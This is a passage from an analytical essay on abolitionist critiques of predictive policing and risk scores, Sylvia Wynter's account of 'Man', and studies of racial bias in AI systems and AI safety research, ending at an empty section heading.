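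Yeshimabeit Milner, who founded Data for Black Lives, makes a similar distinction. In a March 2020 talk, *Abolish Big Data*, she said she wanted to dismantle the industries that concentrate data in a few hands and give control of it to people who need it, not end all use of data. Her best example is a survey that she and a small team of mothers carried out in Miami, where Black babies were three times as likely as white babies to die before their first birthday. They asked 300 women and families about giving birth at the city's public hospital. Milner says the results led to changes there within months.

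Milner also traces big data to slavery. She describes daily reports from a plantation in British Guiana that sorted enslaved people into columns such as field workers, invalids and runaways, and counted livestock the same way. The resemblance doesn't show that big data descends from such reports, just as Simone Browne's comparison of lanterns and cameras doesn't show that one led to the other. But the plantation reports and the Miami survey were both tables of data about Black people, so the contrast between them supports Milner's main point that it matters who collects the data and why.

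Campaigners therefore look beyond the software. In March 2020 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and Free Radicals, a group of activist scientists, published the "algorithmic ecology", a method of mapping the people, institutions and ideas around an algorithm. Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines* lists some of the method's questions, including who wrote the code, who benefits from it and what ideologies it upholds. A map of PredPol might include the professors who designed it, the company that sold it, the police and the residents of Skid Row. Oulmane's *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies* reports that campaigners have also mapped gang databases, bail reform and the data company Palantir. The method can help them anticipate what would remain if the police gave up one program.

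Pruss and sixteen other researchers and activists use the term "carceral AI" for data-driven systems designed to police, imprison and control people. The term covers face recognition, gunshot detectors, software that interprets DNA evidence and scores that set a prisoner's security level. It also covers tools used outside the justice system. Officials in Ramsey County, Minnesota, for example, planned to combine school and county data to predict which children would get into trouble with the law. Parents and local groups learned of the plan in 2018 and organised against it, and the county stopped the project in 2019.

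Pruss and her colleagues accept that reducing bias can sometimes lessen harm, but they object that using a fairer sentencing score still treats locking up "risky" people as the proper response to crime. Their category is useful for following companies that sell similar products to police, prisons and border agencies, but it also covers tools with very different uses. Some programs only forecast burglaries, while DNA software helped free Darryl Pinkins, a Black man who had spent more than two decades in an Indiana prison for a rape he did not commit.

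### Stopping the research

Some abolitionists want scientists to stop developing these systems. In 2020, Harrisburg University announced software that it said could predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias". On 23 June, the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of researchers opposed to the carceral state, released a letter urging the publisher Springer not to print the paper on the software, as reported in Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research*. More than 1,000 people signed it. The signatories also asked Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*.

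The signatories argued that the category of criminality is itself racially biased. Photographs of convicted people, like arrest records, show only whom the police and courts caught. Springer said that it had already rejected the paper, so the letter probably did not cause the rejection. Haverford College reports that several mathematicians called for a boycott of work on predictive policing that same month, and that more than 1,500 other researchers joined them.

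In *The Institutional Capture of Abolitionist Dissent* (2021), Mohapatra and Kuo extended the criticism to research that is critical of policing. They object that studies of predictive software and body cameras rely on police data, sources and perspectives, and so present the police as the solution to police brutality. This is a fair warning for anyone who studies patrols only by talking to officers. But refusing all police data would deprive abolitionists of some of their best evidence. Lum and Isaac needed Oakland's drug records to show whom PredPol would have targeted there, and they used them as evidence of what police had done without accepting them as a measure of crime.

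### A test for reforms

Abolitionists support some partial changes, which they call non-reformist reforms. The French social theorist André Gorz introduced the idea in the 1960s. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) explain in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* that a reformist reform stays within what is practical for the current system, whereas a non-reformist reform starts from what people need in the long term. In criminal justice, a non-reformist reform usually means fewer prisoners and more money for communities.

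Critical Resistance, an organisation that Angela Davis and Ruth Wilson Gilmore helped launch in 1997, turned the idea into four questions to ask about any proposed change to policing. The table shows the answers for four common proposals.

| Proposal | Does it cut police funding? | Does it take away police tools? | Does it reduce the scale of policing? | Does it challenge the idea that police create safety? |
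|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | No | Only if the police drop the system | No | Rarely |
| Public register of systems | No | Not by itself | No | No |
| Ban on predictive software | Only by the cost of the software | Yes | Not necessarily | Depends on the reasons for the ban |
| Budget cut | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Yes, if the money goes to other services |

A bias audit does badly in the table, but the table doesn't cover what people do with the findings. In 2019 an internal audit found gross inconsistencies in how Los Angeles officers applied LASER, the programme that ranked people by points, and the department ended it. An audit is a reformist reform if it can lead only to a corrected score, but it may not be one if it gives residents grounds to demand the end of a programme.

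The same is true of a public register. The families in Ramsey County could organise only once they knew about the plan, so a register would help such campaigns if it listed systems before a city bought them. If it listed them afterwards, it might only reassure people that someone is keeping watch.

If predictive software were banned, police could still plan patrols with ordinary crime maps. A budget cut can reduce the number of officers, but a department might then buy software to make up for the loss. An abolitionist would therefore want both a ban and a budget cut.

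The test measures an institution's power, so it can undervalue help for particular people. Detroit's rules on face searches let the police keep the software, but they may save someone from a wrongful arrest this year. Abolitionists could reasonably support the rules for that reason, but they would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that the rules make face searches more acceptable.

### One tool, opposite conclusions

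Ziosi and Pruss studied how people use evidence of bias by interviewing them about a crime forecasting program. University of Chicago researchers had published the program in 2022, and no police force had deployed it. Its developers also used it to look for bias in enforcement. They found that when crime rose in wealthier parts of Chicago, arrests rose too, while in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They suggested distributing patrols according to need.

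The 18 interviewees were seven people from community organisations, six researchers and five people from the public sector. They used the evidence in six ways, which Ziosi and Pruss call reform, reaffirm, reject, reveal, reframe and repair. Three researchers treated the bias as an allocation problem that the city could fix through reform, by distributing police better. One police officer used the data to reaffirm existing practice, saying, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be".

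The leader of an organisation for people coming out of prison rejected the tool outright. Some researchers preferred to reveal police conduct, and one group had used residents' complaints to build a program that identifies patterns of misconduct. Others wanted to reframe crime as a result of segregation and poverty, and to repair the communities it affects.

People who accept proof of bias can therefore still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks police make a neighbourhood safer may conclude that poor areas need more of them, while someone who thinks police endanger residents will conclude that those areas need fewer. The study also offers some support for the premise about legitimacy, since the officer who defended current patrols said that AI could improve the force's "marketing ability" by presenting it as transparent and accountable.

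Ziosi and Pruss's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction tools. They found many of the participants through referrals, and only eight of the 18 had direct experience or knowledge of the program. One community worker also said that many older Black residents ask for more police because "it's the only tool they know". That explanation may be right, but the residents might disagree, and the study does not report asking them.

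### Los Angeles, Santa Cruz and Oakland

The campaign in Los Angeles is the best-known abolitionist success against police software. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a report on predictive policing in 2018. Pruss writes that nearly half of the "chronic offenders" LASER targeted were Black, in a city where less than a tenth of residents are. The police ended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. The Center for Health Journalism's *A new look at the intersection of predictive policing, poverty and stress* credits the coalition with a crucial role. The campaign was probably not the only cause, since an audit also contributed to the end of LASER and the police chief attributed the end of PredPol to the pandemic's financial strain.

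The month it dropped PredPol, the department launched Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, according to an extract from the coalition's next report, published in Black Agenda Report. The coalition considers this a new name for the old approach. The department had already made "enhancing data-driven policing" the first activity in its 2019–2021 plan for reducing crime. The campaign had ended two programs but not the policy behind them. The algorithmic ecology is meant to help campaigners foresee this kind of outcome.

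Santa Cruz was one of PredPol's first customers, but its police had stopped using the program before the city's 2020 ban. The ban still allows the council to approve a system if it finds that the technology has scientific support, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. An abolitionist would see this exception as a weakness, because a company that passed a fairness test could ask to return.

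Oakland's ban, which the council passed unanimously, also covers biometric surveillance. The police there had considered PredPol and decided against it, so neither city's ban removed a forecasting program that officers were using every day. The bans mainly make it harder for a future police chief to buy one.

Bans have little effect on companies, which can sell elsewhere. Spitler reports in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026) that Palantir has sold police the latest version of its Gotham platform with assurances that it can pinpoint potential crime locations. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin has a more basic doubt about bans, arguing in *Racializing Algorithms* that both adjusting and abolishing algorithms can leave in place the assumptions about race that made algorithms look like a solution to mass imprisonment. Los Angeles fits her argument fairly well, since the police there still had the same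 view of whom to watch after they lost their software.

### Could a reformed prison be just?

Tommie Shelby, a Black philosopher at Harvard, challenges the first premise in *The Idea of Prison Abolition* (2022), which is largely a reply to Angela Davis. He agrees with Davis that American prisons are often inhumane and hold far too many people, and that an unjust society has less standing to condemn those it has wronged. But he doesn't think this makes imprisonment wrong in itself, because a state could protect others by imprisoning people who have committed serious crimes, and could do so in decent conditions, without forced labour or racial discrimination. Shelby also doubts that social justice would remove all serious violence, and if he is right, even a just society might need some prisons.

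The comparison with slavery is weaker on this account. Enslaved people had done nothing to justify their captivity, and slaveholders kept them to exploit them. A prison can hold someone for a wrong they committed and release them when their sentence ends.

Abolitionists can reply that software companies sell to existing prisons, not the ones Shelby describes. Someone could accept his whole argument and still oppose the use of risk scores in an overcrowded county jail. But that person would have to reconsider if the jail improved, whereas an abolitionist would not. Shelby's argument therefore undermines the claim that no correction could ever make such a tool acceptable, but not the case against many tools now in use.

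### Crime and what Black residents want

Crime also harms Black communities. Salib cites a 2022 study by Aaron Chalfin and colleagues, which estimated that every 10 to 17 additional police officers prevent about one homicide a year, with a larger per capita effect for Black victims. But the study also found that larger police forces make more arrests for minor offences, and that these arrests fall disproportionately on Black people.

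Black Americans view the police much less favourably than white Americans do, but in a Gallup poll that *Five Ethical Challenges* cites, 61% of them wanted the police to spend the same amount of time in their area and 19% wanted more. Abolitionists reply that respondents to such polls are asked only about more or fewer police, not whether they would rather spend the money on housing or mental health care. This is a reasonable criticism of the poll, but it doesn't show that the respondents would choose abolition.

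Support for cuts has also been fragile. In June 2020, a month after Minneapolis police murdered George Floyd, 41% of Democrats wanted to reduce police funding. By autumn 2021, after a rise in homicides, 25% did. Minneapolis never carried out its council's pledge to disband the force.

Abolitionists want to replace the police, not just remove them, but Salib doubts the substitutes are ready. CAHOOTS, a service in Eugene, Oregon, began sending mental health workers to emergencies in 1989 and handled about 17% of the city's emergency calls. Fewer than 2% of its cases involved a reported crime, and the crime was trespass. CAHOOTS stopped operating in Eugene in 2025 after losing funding. Studies of violence interrupters, who try to talk people out of shootings, have had mixed results.

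This evidence shows that small programmes have not yet replaced the police. We can infer less from it about what a city could do with a large part of its police budget, because no American city has tried. Abolitionists who want to replace the police gradually, as other services are shown to work, have a good answer to Salib. The answer is weaker for those who want immediate deep cuts, since his evidence suggests that crime would rise before the alternatives were in place.

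### Abolition by algorithm

Salib agrees with abolitionists that policing and prison do great harm and that ordinary reform cannot remove most of it. But he proposes using machine learning to cut both institutions only until further cuts would increase crime, an approach he calls "Algorithmic Abolitionism".

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and police rearrest 140 of those released. A court could instead use an algorithm to rank all 1,000 by risk and release the lowest-risk defendants first, stopping when the predicted number of rearrests reaches 140. If the algorithm ranks people more accurately than the judges do, the court might release 826. The number in jail would fall from 300 to 174, or by 42%.

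Salib takes the size of this reduction from a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), based on records from New York. They found that judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and that police rearrested 62.7% of those released. The judges had also jailed many people who posed little risk. Salib makes similar estimates for other parts of the system.

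| Part of the system | Possible change, by Salib's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial | 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people | Simulation with New York court records |
| Parole | Release 50% to 80% of eligible prisoners instead of 20% | Simulation with New York parole records |
| Street stops | 42% to 88% fewer | Weapons found in past New York stops |
| Police patrols | At least 50% fewer | Extrapolation from forecasting trials |
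| Traffic stops | Nearly all replaced | Cameras that detect offences |

The estimates for jail are the most convincing. The lower figure assumes that everyone the judges jailed would have offended if released, which is very unlikely. But the algorithm was trained mainly to predict missed court dates, and a version that predicts rearrest would inherit any racial bias in police arrests.

The parole estimate is weaker than it looks, because the claim that crime would not increase seems to refer to the rearrest rate among people released and not to the number of crimes. New York's boards released 20 of every 100 eligible prisoners, and police rearrested 33% of those released within three years, or about seven people. Salib reports that an algorithm that released the same number could reduce the rate to 10% at best. If it released 80, the other 60 would be riskier than the first 20, so police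 would rearrest at least eight people and probably many more. Most of these prisoners would eventually leave prison anyway, so some of the extra crimes might only happen sooner.

Salib admits that his figures for patrols are speculative. They rely on the finding that PredPol's algorithm was about twice as good as police analysts at predicting crime. In Los Angeles, it predicted 4.7% of crimes and the analysts predicted 2.2%. Halving a city's patrols on that evidence would be a large risk.

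### Why existing scores have freed so few people

States have already tried to reduce imprisonment with risk scores. Virginia aimed to divert 25% of certain offenders from prison, but the policy produced no net change in imprisonment. Kentucky's score led to only a trivial increase in releases before trial. Salib blames the judges, who could ignore the recommendations and often did. He suggests making them explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation, or state their own predictions so that others can check their accuracy. He thinks the algorithm's decision might eventually be final. Wisconsin's supreme court suggested in 2016 that removing a judge's discretion to disregard a score would violate due process, though Salib disagrees.

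In Virginia, judges gave harsher sentences to young and Black defendants than to older and white defendants with the same score. Pruss instead takes this as evidence that even a statistically fair tool can worsen discrimination once people use it. Salib could answer that binding rules would solve this problem. But such rules would also give a defendant less chance to explain why the score was wrong about him.

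The evidence from New Jersey is more hopeful. In 2017 the state nearly abolished cash bail and gave judges a risk score to use instead. According to its courts, New Jersey had about 6,000 fewer people in jail in October 2018 than in October 2012, including about 3,000 fewer Black people. But the fall began before the new law took effect, and ending cash bail would have freed many people without any score, so nobody can say how much the algorithm contributed.

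### Fewer prisoners or a fairer share?

Black people made up 54% of New Jersey's jail population in both years. A fairness measure that looked only at shares would find no improvement, although thousands fewer Black people were in jail. Salib proposes a measure called "bias-impact" to capture this difference:

bias-impact = 1 − (*A*₂ − *F*₂) ÷ (*A*₁ − *F*₁)

*A* is the number of people in a disadvantaged group who suffer the harm, and *F* is the number who would suffer it under a fair policy, before (1) and after (2) the change. Salib imagines a country with a million prisoners, 33% of them Black, although Black people are 12% of the population. If fairness means imprisonment in proportion to population, 210,000 Black people are in prison unfairly. A new policy cuts the total to 100,000 prisoners, of whom 40% are Black. The number of Black people imprisoned unfairly falls to 28,000, so the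 bias-impact is 87%, even though the Black share of prisoners has risen.

This is a useful correction to measures that ignore how many people a system harms. But it can obscure that the remaining prisoners would be more disproportionately Black, and that the public would have a scientific-looking reason to think they belonged in prison. Salib accepts that unequal shares can feed stereotypes. He would require a policy to do the most for the group that is currently worst off, and to leave the worst-off people better off than any practical alternative would.

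### Who sets the threshold?

Salib considers his proposal a non-reformist reform. Judged by Critical Resistance's questions, it would reduce the scale of policing more than most bans have. But it would give the state more powerful tools. It would also strengthen the idea that police and prisons create safety, because it would keep them wherever an algorithm predicts that they would prevent crime.

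By Salib's figures, New York could instead use the same algorithm to cut rearrests by more than two-thirds while still releasing 20% of eligible prisoners. He sees this as the basis for a bargain in which abolitionists get fewer prisoners and their opponents get less crime. An abolitionist might reasonably distrust the bargain, because a later legislature could lower the risk threshold and use the same software to fill the prisons again.

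The method itself also poses a problem, because the 174 people left in jail in the example of 1,000 defendants would include some whom judges now release. The state would be jailing them because of a prediction, and some of them would never have committed another crime. A county could avoid this by forbidding judges to jail anyone they would otherwise have released, but each extra release would then slightly increase the expected number of crimes. Salib's promise that crime will not rise depends on jailing some people who now go free. Abolitionists who reject that exchange would have to accept some additional crime in order to have fewer people in jail.

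## Whose idea of the human do AI systems and AI research assume?

Salib and the abolitionists disagree about how many people the state should imprison, but both count every prisoner as fully human. Sylvia Wynter doubts that Western institutions do. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), she argues that they treat the well-being of Man, the Western bourgeois model of a person, as if it were everyone's well-being. Other scholars have since examined whether the data behind AI systems, the way developers build them and research on AI safety assume this model.

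### How Man came to stand for humanity

Wynter uses "descriptive statement", a term she borrows from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, for a society's account of what a human being is. People also learn from this account whom to admire and whom to look down on. They write it themselves but experience it as fact handed down by ancestors, God or nature. Schools and scholars pass it on, usually without noticing that it is an account.

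In medieval Europe, the account of the human was Christian. It held that human beings were sinful by nature and needed the Church to save them, so celibate clergy ranked above everyone else. Scholars saw the same order in the sky, where perfect heavens turned around a base and motionless earth. Heretics, infidels and pagans fell outside this idea of a true self.

Renaissance writers changed the account. In the fifteenth century, the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola retold the story of Adam without the Fall. In his version, God tells Adam to shape himself, either by sinking towards the beasts or by using his reason to rise towards the angels. The new ideal was a rational man who obeyed the laws of the state, and this is Wynter's first version of Man. She credits the change with weakening the clergy's control over knowledge and helping Copernicus to argue that a universe made for human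 beings must be one they can understand. But if reason made people human, anyone whom Europeans judged irrational counted as less than human.

Spain soon used this idea to justify its conquest of the Americas. Church doctrine let Christians enslave people who had refused Christ and take their land, but nobody had preached to the peoples of the Americas, so they had not refused him. Spanish expeditions tried to get around this by reading out a demand that they convert and submit. The Cenú people replied that the pope must have been drunk, since he had given away what was not his. Royal advisers then turned to Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. The justification for conquest now depended on what kind of people the conquered were, rather than on whether they had rejected Christianity.

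In the 1550s, the royal historian Ginés de Sepúlveda defended this position against the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas. Sepúlveda wrote that Indigenous Americans were to Spaniards almost "as monkeys are to men", and he took the Aztecs' human sacrifices as proof that they lacked reason. Las Casas answered that the Aztecs were reasoning about the good of their community, but from a mistaken belief about God. Wynter admires this reply because Las Casas tried to understand another way of being human, which Sepúlveda saw only as a lack of his own.

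### How Blackness became the opposite of Man

Sepúlveda's argument was about Indigenous Americans, and Wynter extends it to Africans "by extrapolation". She also gives other reasons why Europeans ranked Africans lowest. By the late 1530s Spain had declared Indigenous people legally free, though they were not always free in practice, but it continued to enslave Africans. Las Casas himself had proposed bringing in African slaves to spare Indigenous people. He believed traders had acquired the Africans lawfully, and he bitterly regretted his proposal when he learned otherwise. Christians had also long associated blackness with evil. They painted demons black, and they read the biblical curse on the descendants of Noah's son Ham as a curse on Black people.

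In Wynter's view, Europeans were unusual because they presented their own norm as true for everyone and conquest gave them the power to act on it, not because they preferred their own looks. A seventeenth-century Spanish missionary reported that people in the Congo considered the darkest skin the most beautiful and found Europeans ugly.

The second version of Man dates from the nineteenth century. Darwin described human beings as evolved organisms, and the economist Thomas Malthus described them as competitors for scarce food. The ideal person became a successful breadwinner or investor, and Europeans ranked peoples by how far they had supposedly evolved, with Black people at the bottom. Wynter accepts evolution and calls biology's successes "dazzling", but she objects to the belief that evolution also assigned people their places in society. Like the feedback loop in predictive policing,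 that belief appears to confirm itself, because a society can deny Black people schooling and work and then treat their poverty as proof that nature selected against them.

Since people wrote these descriptions, Wynter thinks they can write others. The scholar Katherine McKittrick, quoted by Global Social Theory, describes Wynter's aim as "undoing and unsettling" Western ideas of the human. Wynter is not asking for Black people to be included in Man or for another group to take his place. Histories like hers are one reason some scholars treat anti-Blackness as distinct from racism in general, a position Jackson (2025) describes in *Anti-Blackness*.

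Much of Wynter's account is well documented. Sepúlveda compared people with monkeys, and the naturalist Linnaeus wrote that laws governed Europeans and caprice governed Africans. Her stronger claim is that a degraded Black figure was "indispensable" to the West's idea of itself. By her own account, all three monotheisms had linked blackness with a curse long before the Renaissance, so the inventors of Man inherited contempt for Black people and restated it in new terms. This shows continuity, but it doesn't show that the idea of a rational human being depended on that contempt to develop.

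### A word network and the word "beast"

Dancy and Saucier asked whether Man persists in data that developers have already tried to correct. They audited ConceptNet, an open-source network that links words and phrases by meaning. A companion system combines these links with patterns in large collections of text to turn each term into a list of numbers, which the developers had adjusted to reduce racial and gender stereotypes. Comparing two lists gives a relatedness score, which is higher when the terms are closer in meaning or use and can fall below zero.

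Dancy and Saucier compared 11 terms for race and gender with eight words for humanity or civility and eight for the savage, animal or inhuman. These are some of the scores.

| Term | "beast" | "savage" | "animal" | "human" | "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 0.324 | 0.194 | 0.024 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| White man | 0.031 | 0.004 | −0.070 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Man | 0.160 | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0.282 | 0.494 |
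| Black woman | 0.054 | −0.045 | 0.154 | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| White woman | 0.041 | −0.051 | −0.022 | 0.132 | 0.347 |
| African American | −0.057 | −0.107 | −0.053 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| Caucasian | −0.007 | −0.048 | −0.031 | 0.161 | 0.085 |

"Black man" scored higher than "white man" on all eight of the savage or animal words. "White man" scored higher on seven of the eight human words, all except "human" itself. Dancy and Saucier conclude that de-biasing had not removed the old racial hierarchy. They explain this using computer scientist Herbert Simon's scheme, in which every made object has a goal, an inner environment and an outer environment. Adjusting the numbers changes only the inner environment, not the society that wrote the text and decides what the system is for.

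However, "black man" had only six links in the network, compared with 41 for "white man" and more than 1,000 for "man", so one odd source could have had a large effect on its scores. For example, "the Black Man" is an old English name for the devil, which Hawthorne uses in *The Scarlet Letter*. If a dictionary entry for that sense raised the score for "beast", the score would be poor evidence of how people describe Black men now, though it would fit Wynter's history of demons painted black. The network is open, so anyone could check this.

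The pattern also changes with the wording. "African American" was less related than "Caucasian" to "beast" and to seven of the eight savage or animal words. "Caucasian" scored higher on six of the eight human words, which gives Dancy and Saucier some support. But if the network as a whole placed Black people closer to animals, the result should not depend so heavily on one phrase.

"Black woman" had no links, so the system had to estimate its numbers. For an unknown term, it removes letters from the end until the remainder matches the beginning of terms it knows, then averages the numbers for those terms. Shortening "black woman" to "black wo" could bring in "black wolf" or "black woodpecker", which may be why "black woman" scored higher for "animal" than "man" did. Dancy and Saucier treat the missing entry as erasure, and it is stronger evidence than any of the scores. A network meant to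 hold common knowledge had nothing on Black women, though it had only nine links for "white woman".

The audit dates from 2021, and large language models now do much of the work such networks once did. Törnberg's 2026 experiments, in which 19 models penalised African American English, are better evidence that stereotypes can survive correction in newer systems. As Dancy and Saucier point out, de-biasing can still erase a record of what a system used to contain, so developers should document each change.

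They looked for the same gap in AI ethics, using a 2019 review of ethics guidelines from around the world. Of the 64 documents the review cited on justice and fairness, nine had some discussion of racism. None discussed anti-Blackness, partly because few companies or governments use that term. It is more telling that the other 55 had no substantive discussion of racism, and that 37 of them barely mentioned race, if at all.

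### Six stages of building an AI system

In *Identifying Potential Inlets of Man in the Artificial Intelligence Development Process*, Workman and Dancy (2023) look for the points at which developers bring the idea of Man into their systems. They combined published guides from Microsoft and others into a typical six-stage process: identifying a problem, choosing a development process and tools, preparing data, building the model, deploying it and monitoring it.

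At the start, a company may have no problem to solve beyond making money. Workman and Dancy's example is OpenAI, which used workers, many of them people of colour, to sort through violent and sexually abusive text for around $2 an hour. This work helped make ChatGPT possible, but users seldom hear about it. Workman and Dancy say less about the choice of process, except that a team that repeats its steps may get different results from one that goes through them once.

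When developers prepare data, they judge which records are normal. They "clean" a dataset by correcting or deleting entries that look wrong, and they decide what counts as an outlier. If a team deletes every patient record without a home address, for instance, the model will be trained without data on homeless people.

While building the model, developers choose a measure of success. Workman and Dancy ask readers to imagine two models and a population in which 10% of people belong to a minority. With 1,000 people, the results would be:

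| | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 right | 0 right | 90% |
| Model B | 810 right | 50 right | 86% |

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose Model A, which is wrong about every member of the minority. Reporting accuracy for each group would expose the problem, but it would not settle which model to use. Model B makes 140 mistakes to Model A's 100, and 90 of those 140 are about people Model A gets right. If developers knew who belonged to which group, they could use Model A for the majority and Model B for the minority and reach 95% accuracy. But that would mean treating people differently by race, which colour-blind rules discourage.

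Workman and Dancy also criticize bootstrapping, a way of making more training data by drawing repeatedly from the data a team already has, because they think it increases the racism in the original data. But random resampling preserves a bias and does not normally increase it, because it keeps each group's share of the data about the same on average. For example, a group that makes up 10% of the original data will make up about 10% of the larger set.

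Developers monitor accuracy after deployment, and here too an average can hide a failure. If accuracy for a 10% minority dropped from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy would fall by only four percentage points, which might not prompt a repair. Workman and Dancy add that the choice of servers and data sources can disadvantage some communities.

The accuracy example applies to any minority, including left-handed people, so it doesn't require Wynter's theory, which is meant to explain why the same people keep ending up in the neglected 10% and why nobody checks. Some evidence suggests that who gets neglected depends on who builds the system and with what data. In 2019, NIST found that some face recognition programs developed in Asia did not make many more false matches for Asian faces than for white ones. This fits Wynter's view that people build around their own norm, but it also suggests that better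 data can change the result. Workman and Dancy did not observe any development teams, so their six stages are best read as places to investigate.

### Race in AI safety research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) apply Wynter's argument to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep highly capable systems under control and prevent their misuse. They argue that the field's definition of safety works as a descriptive statement, because it determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Unlike most writers who draw on Wynter, they turned the idea into predictions and stated beforehand what would count against each.

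The study covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. After a more detailed second reading, 2,182 papers remained in safety and 4,226 in ethics. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics.

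Silva and Oduro predicted that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety researchers publish. The prediction would be wrong if this research had grown alongside safety research at the machine learning and language conferences. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 139 (55%) appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all papers. The four machine learning conferences, which published most of the safety research, had 30. But the language conferences, where safety researchers also publish, had 85, or a third of the papers on race compared with a fifth of all papers. Yearly counts of race papers at the machine learning and language conferences would test the prediction more directly.

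They also predicted that safety researchers would measure models and rarely study people. It would have counted against this prediction if safety papers had drawn on participants, systems in use and audits about as often as ethics papers did.

| Evidence used | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
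| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The difference is clear, but Silva and Oduro go too far when they say that most research on harm to Black communities uses the kinds of evidence that safety research lacks. Of the 77 papers that named Black communities, 21% drew on participants, 19% on systems in use and 14% on audits. Even if no paper used more than one of these, the total would be only 54%. Measuring models can also expose racism, as Hofmann and colleagues showed with dialect.

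Finally, they expected researchers to describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem, even when safety measures cause it. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, or the training that makes models behave as developers want, harm speakers of African American English. Of the 2,182 safety papers, none named Black communities and eight mentioned race, six of them only as a column in a dataset. One of the other two presented a method for studying the inner workings of image generators, which could be used to look for bias. The other drew on Indigenous thought in an argument about controlling AI.

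### How far the counts can be trusted

The study covers only titles and abstracts, so it misses any discussion of race in the body of a paper. It also leaves out workshops, journals and company reports. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and just one of those was mainly about biological risk, which AI companies treat as one of the gravest dangers. Conference abstracts are therefore a poor guide to what the field considers catastrophic, and a topic's absence from them is weak evidence that researchers don't care about it.

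The language model's labels seem fairly reliable on race. A second model's labels matched them almost perfectly on which papers named Black communities. After allowing for chance, they matched less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. One of the researchers checked the 131 labels that differed and chose the original in 96. Nobody checked the papers that both models labeled the same way, and both labels could have been wrong.

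The definition of safety is a harder problem. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, so they acknowledge that the finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". They chose this definition because AI companies act on it. Most companies' published safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial harm.

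They answer that three of their measures do not depend on the label: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where they publish. This is most convincing for the place of publication, which is a matter of record. The count of safety papers that mention race does depend on the label, since the sorting rule had already moved most papers on racial bias elsewhere. Vocabulary is an intermediate case, because the model coded it separately but was given each paper's label when it did so, and words such as "bias" and "fairness" count as ethics vocabulary.

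A different definition of safety would change the totals considerably. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader one that includes reliability. Silva and Oduro's collection contains 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, but Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% of them in that class. Counting mentions of race in all 1,882 would be a useful check, because Silva and Oduro's sorting rule was not used to choose them.

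### Do safety and ethics divide the work?

A safety researcher could accept all these counts and reply that the two fields divide the work, just as a malaria specialist can study malaria without denying that cancer matters. A paper on how a model stores facts may have no reason to mention race. Many safety researchers also worry about disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, that would kill Black people along with everyone else. Research on ethics has continued to grow alongside research on safety, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, although its share of papers at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%.

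Some prominent figures rank the work as well as dividing it. Silva and Oduro quote an answer that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that "once we're all extinct" other issues "cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called machines replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro object that whoever defines a catastrophe decides whose losses count. But extinction would be a catastrophe for Black people by any definition, so someone can put it first without valuing them less. Whether it should come first depends on how likely it is and how far research can reduce the risk. If humanity survives, the harm people suffer in the meantime will still matter.

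Silva and Oduro also rely on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the intellectual roots of AI safety to eugenics, the movement to breed supposedly better human beings. Those roots are a reason to examine the field's assumptions about intelligence, but they do not show that its warnings are false. Fairness researchers, for example, use regression every day, an idea developed by Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics".

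In practice, the division of labour works only if both fields get funding and their researchers talk to each other. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson reported that major companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. If a safety filter silences Black users, an ethics researcher may discover the fault, but a safety engineer has to fix it. Silva and Oduro cite Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship as evidence that the two communities are separate.

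The boundary between the fields is not fixed either. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. Nvidia's framework requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) treats whose water a data centre uses and whose job disappears as safety questions. Companies could therefore treat racial harm as a safety matter without giving up their work on catastrophic risks.

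### Can counts of papers test a claim about history?

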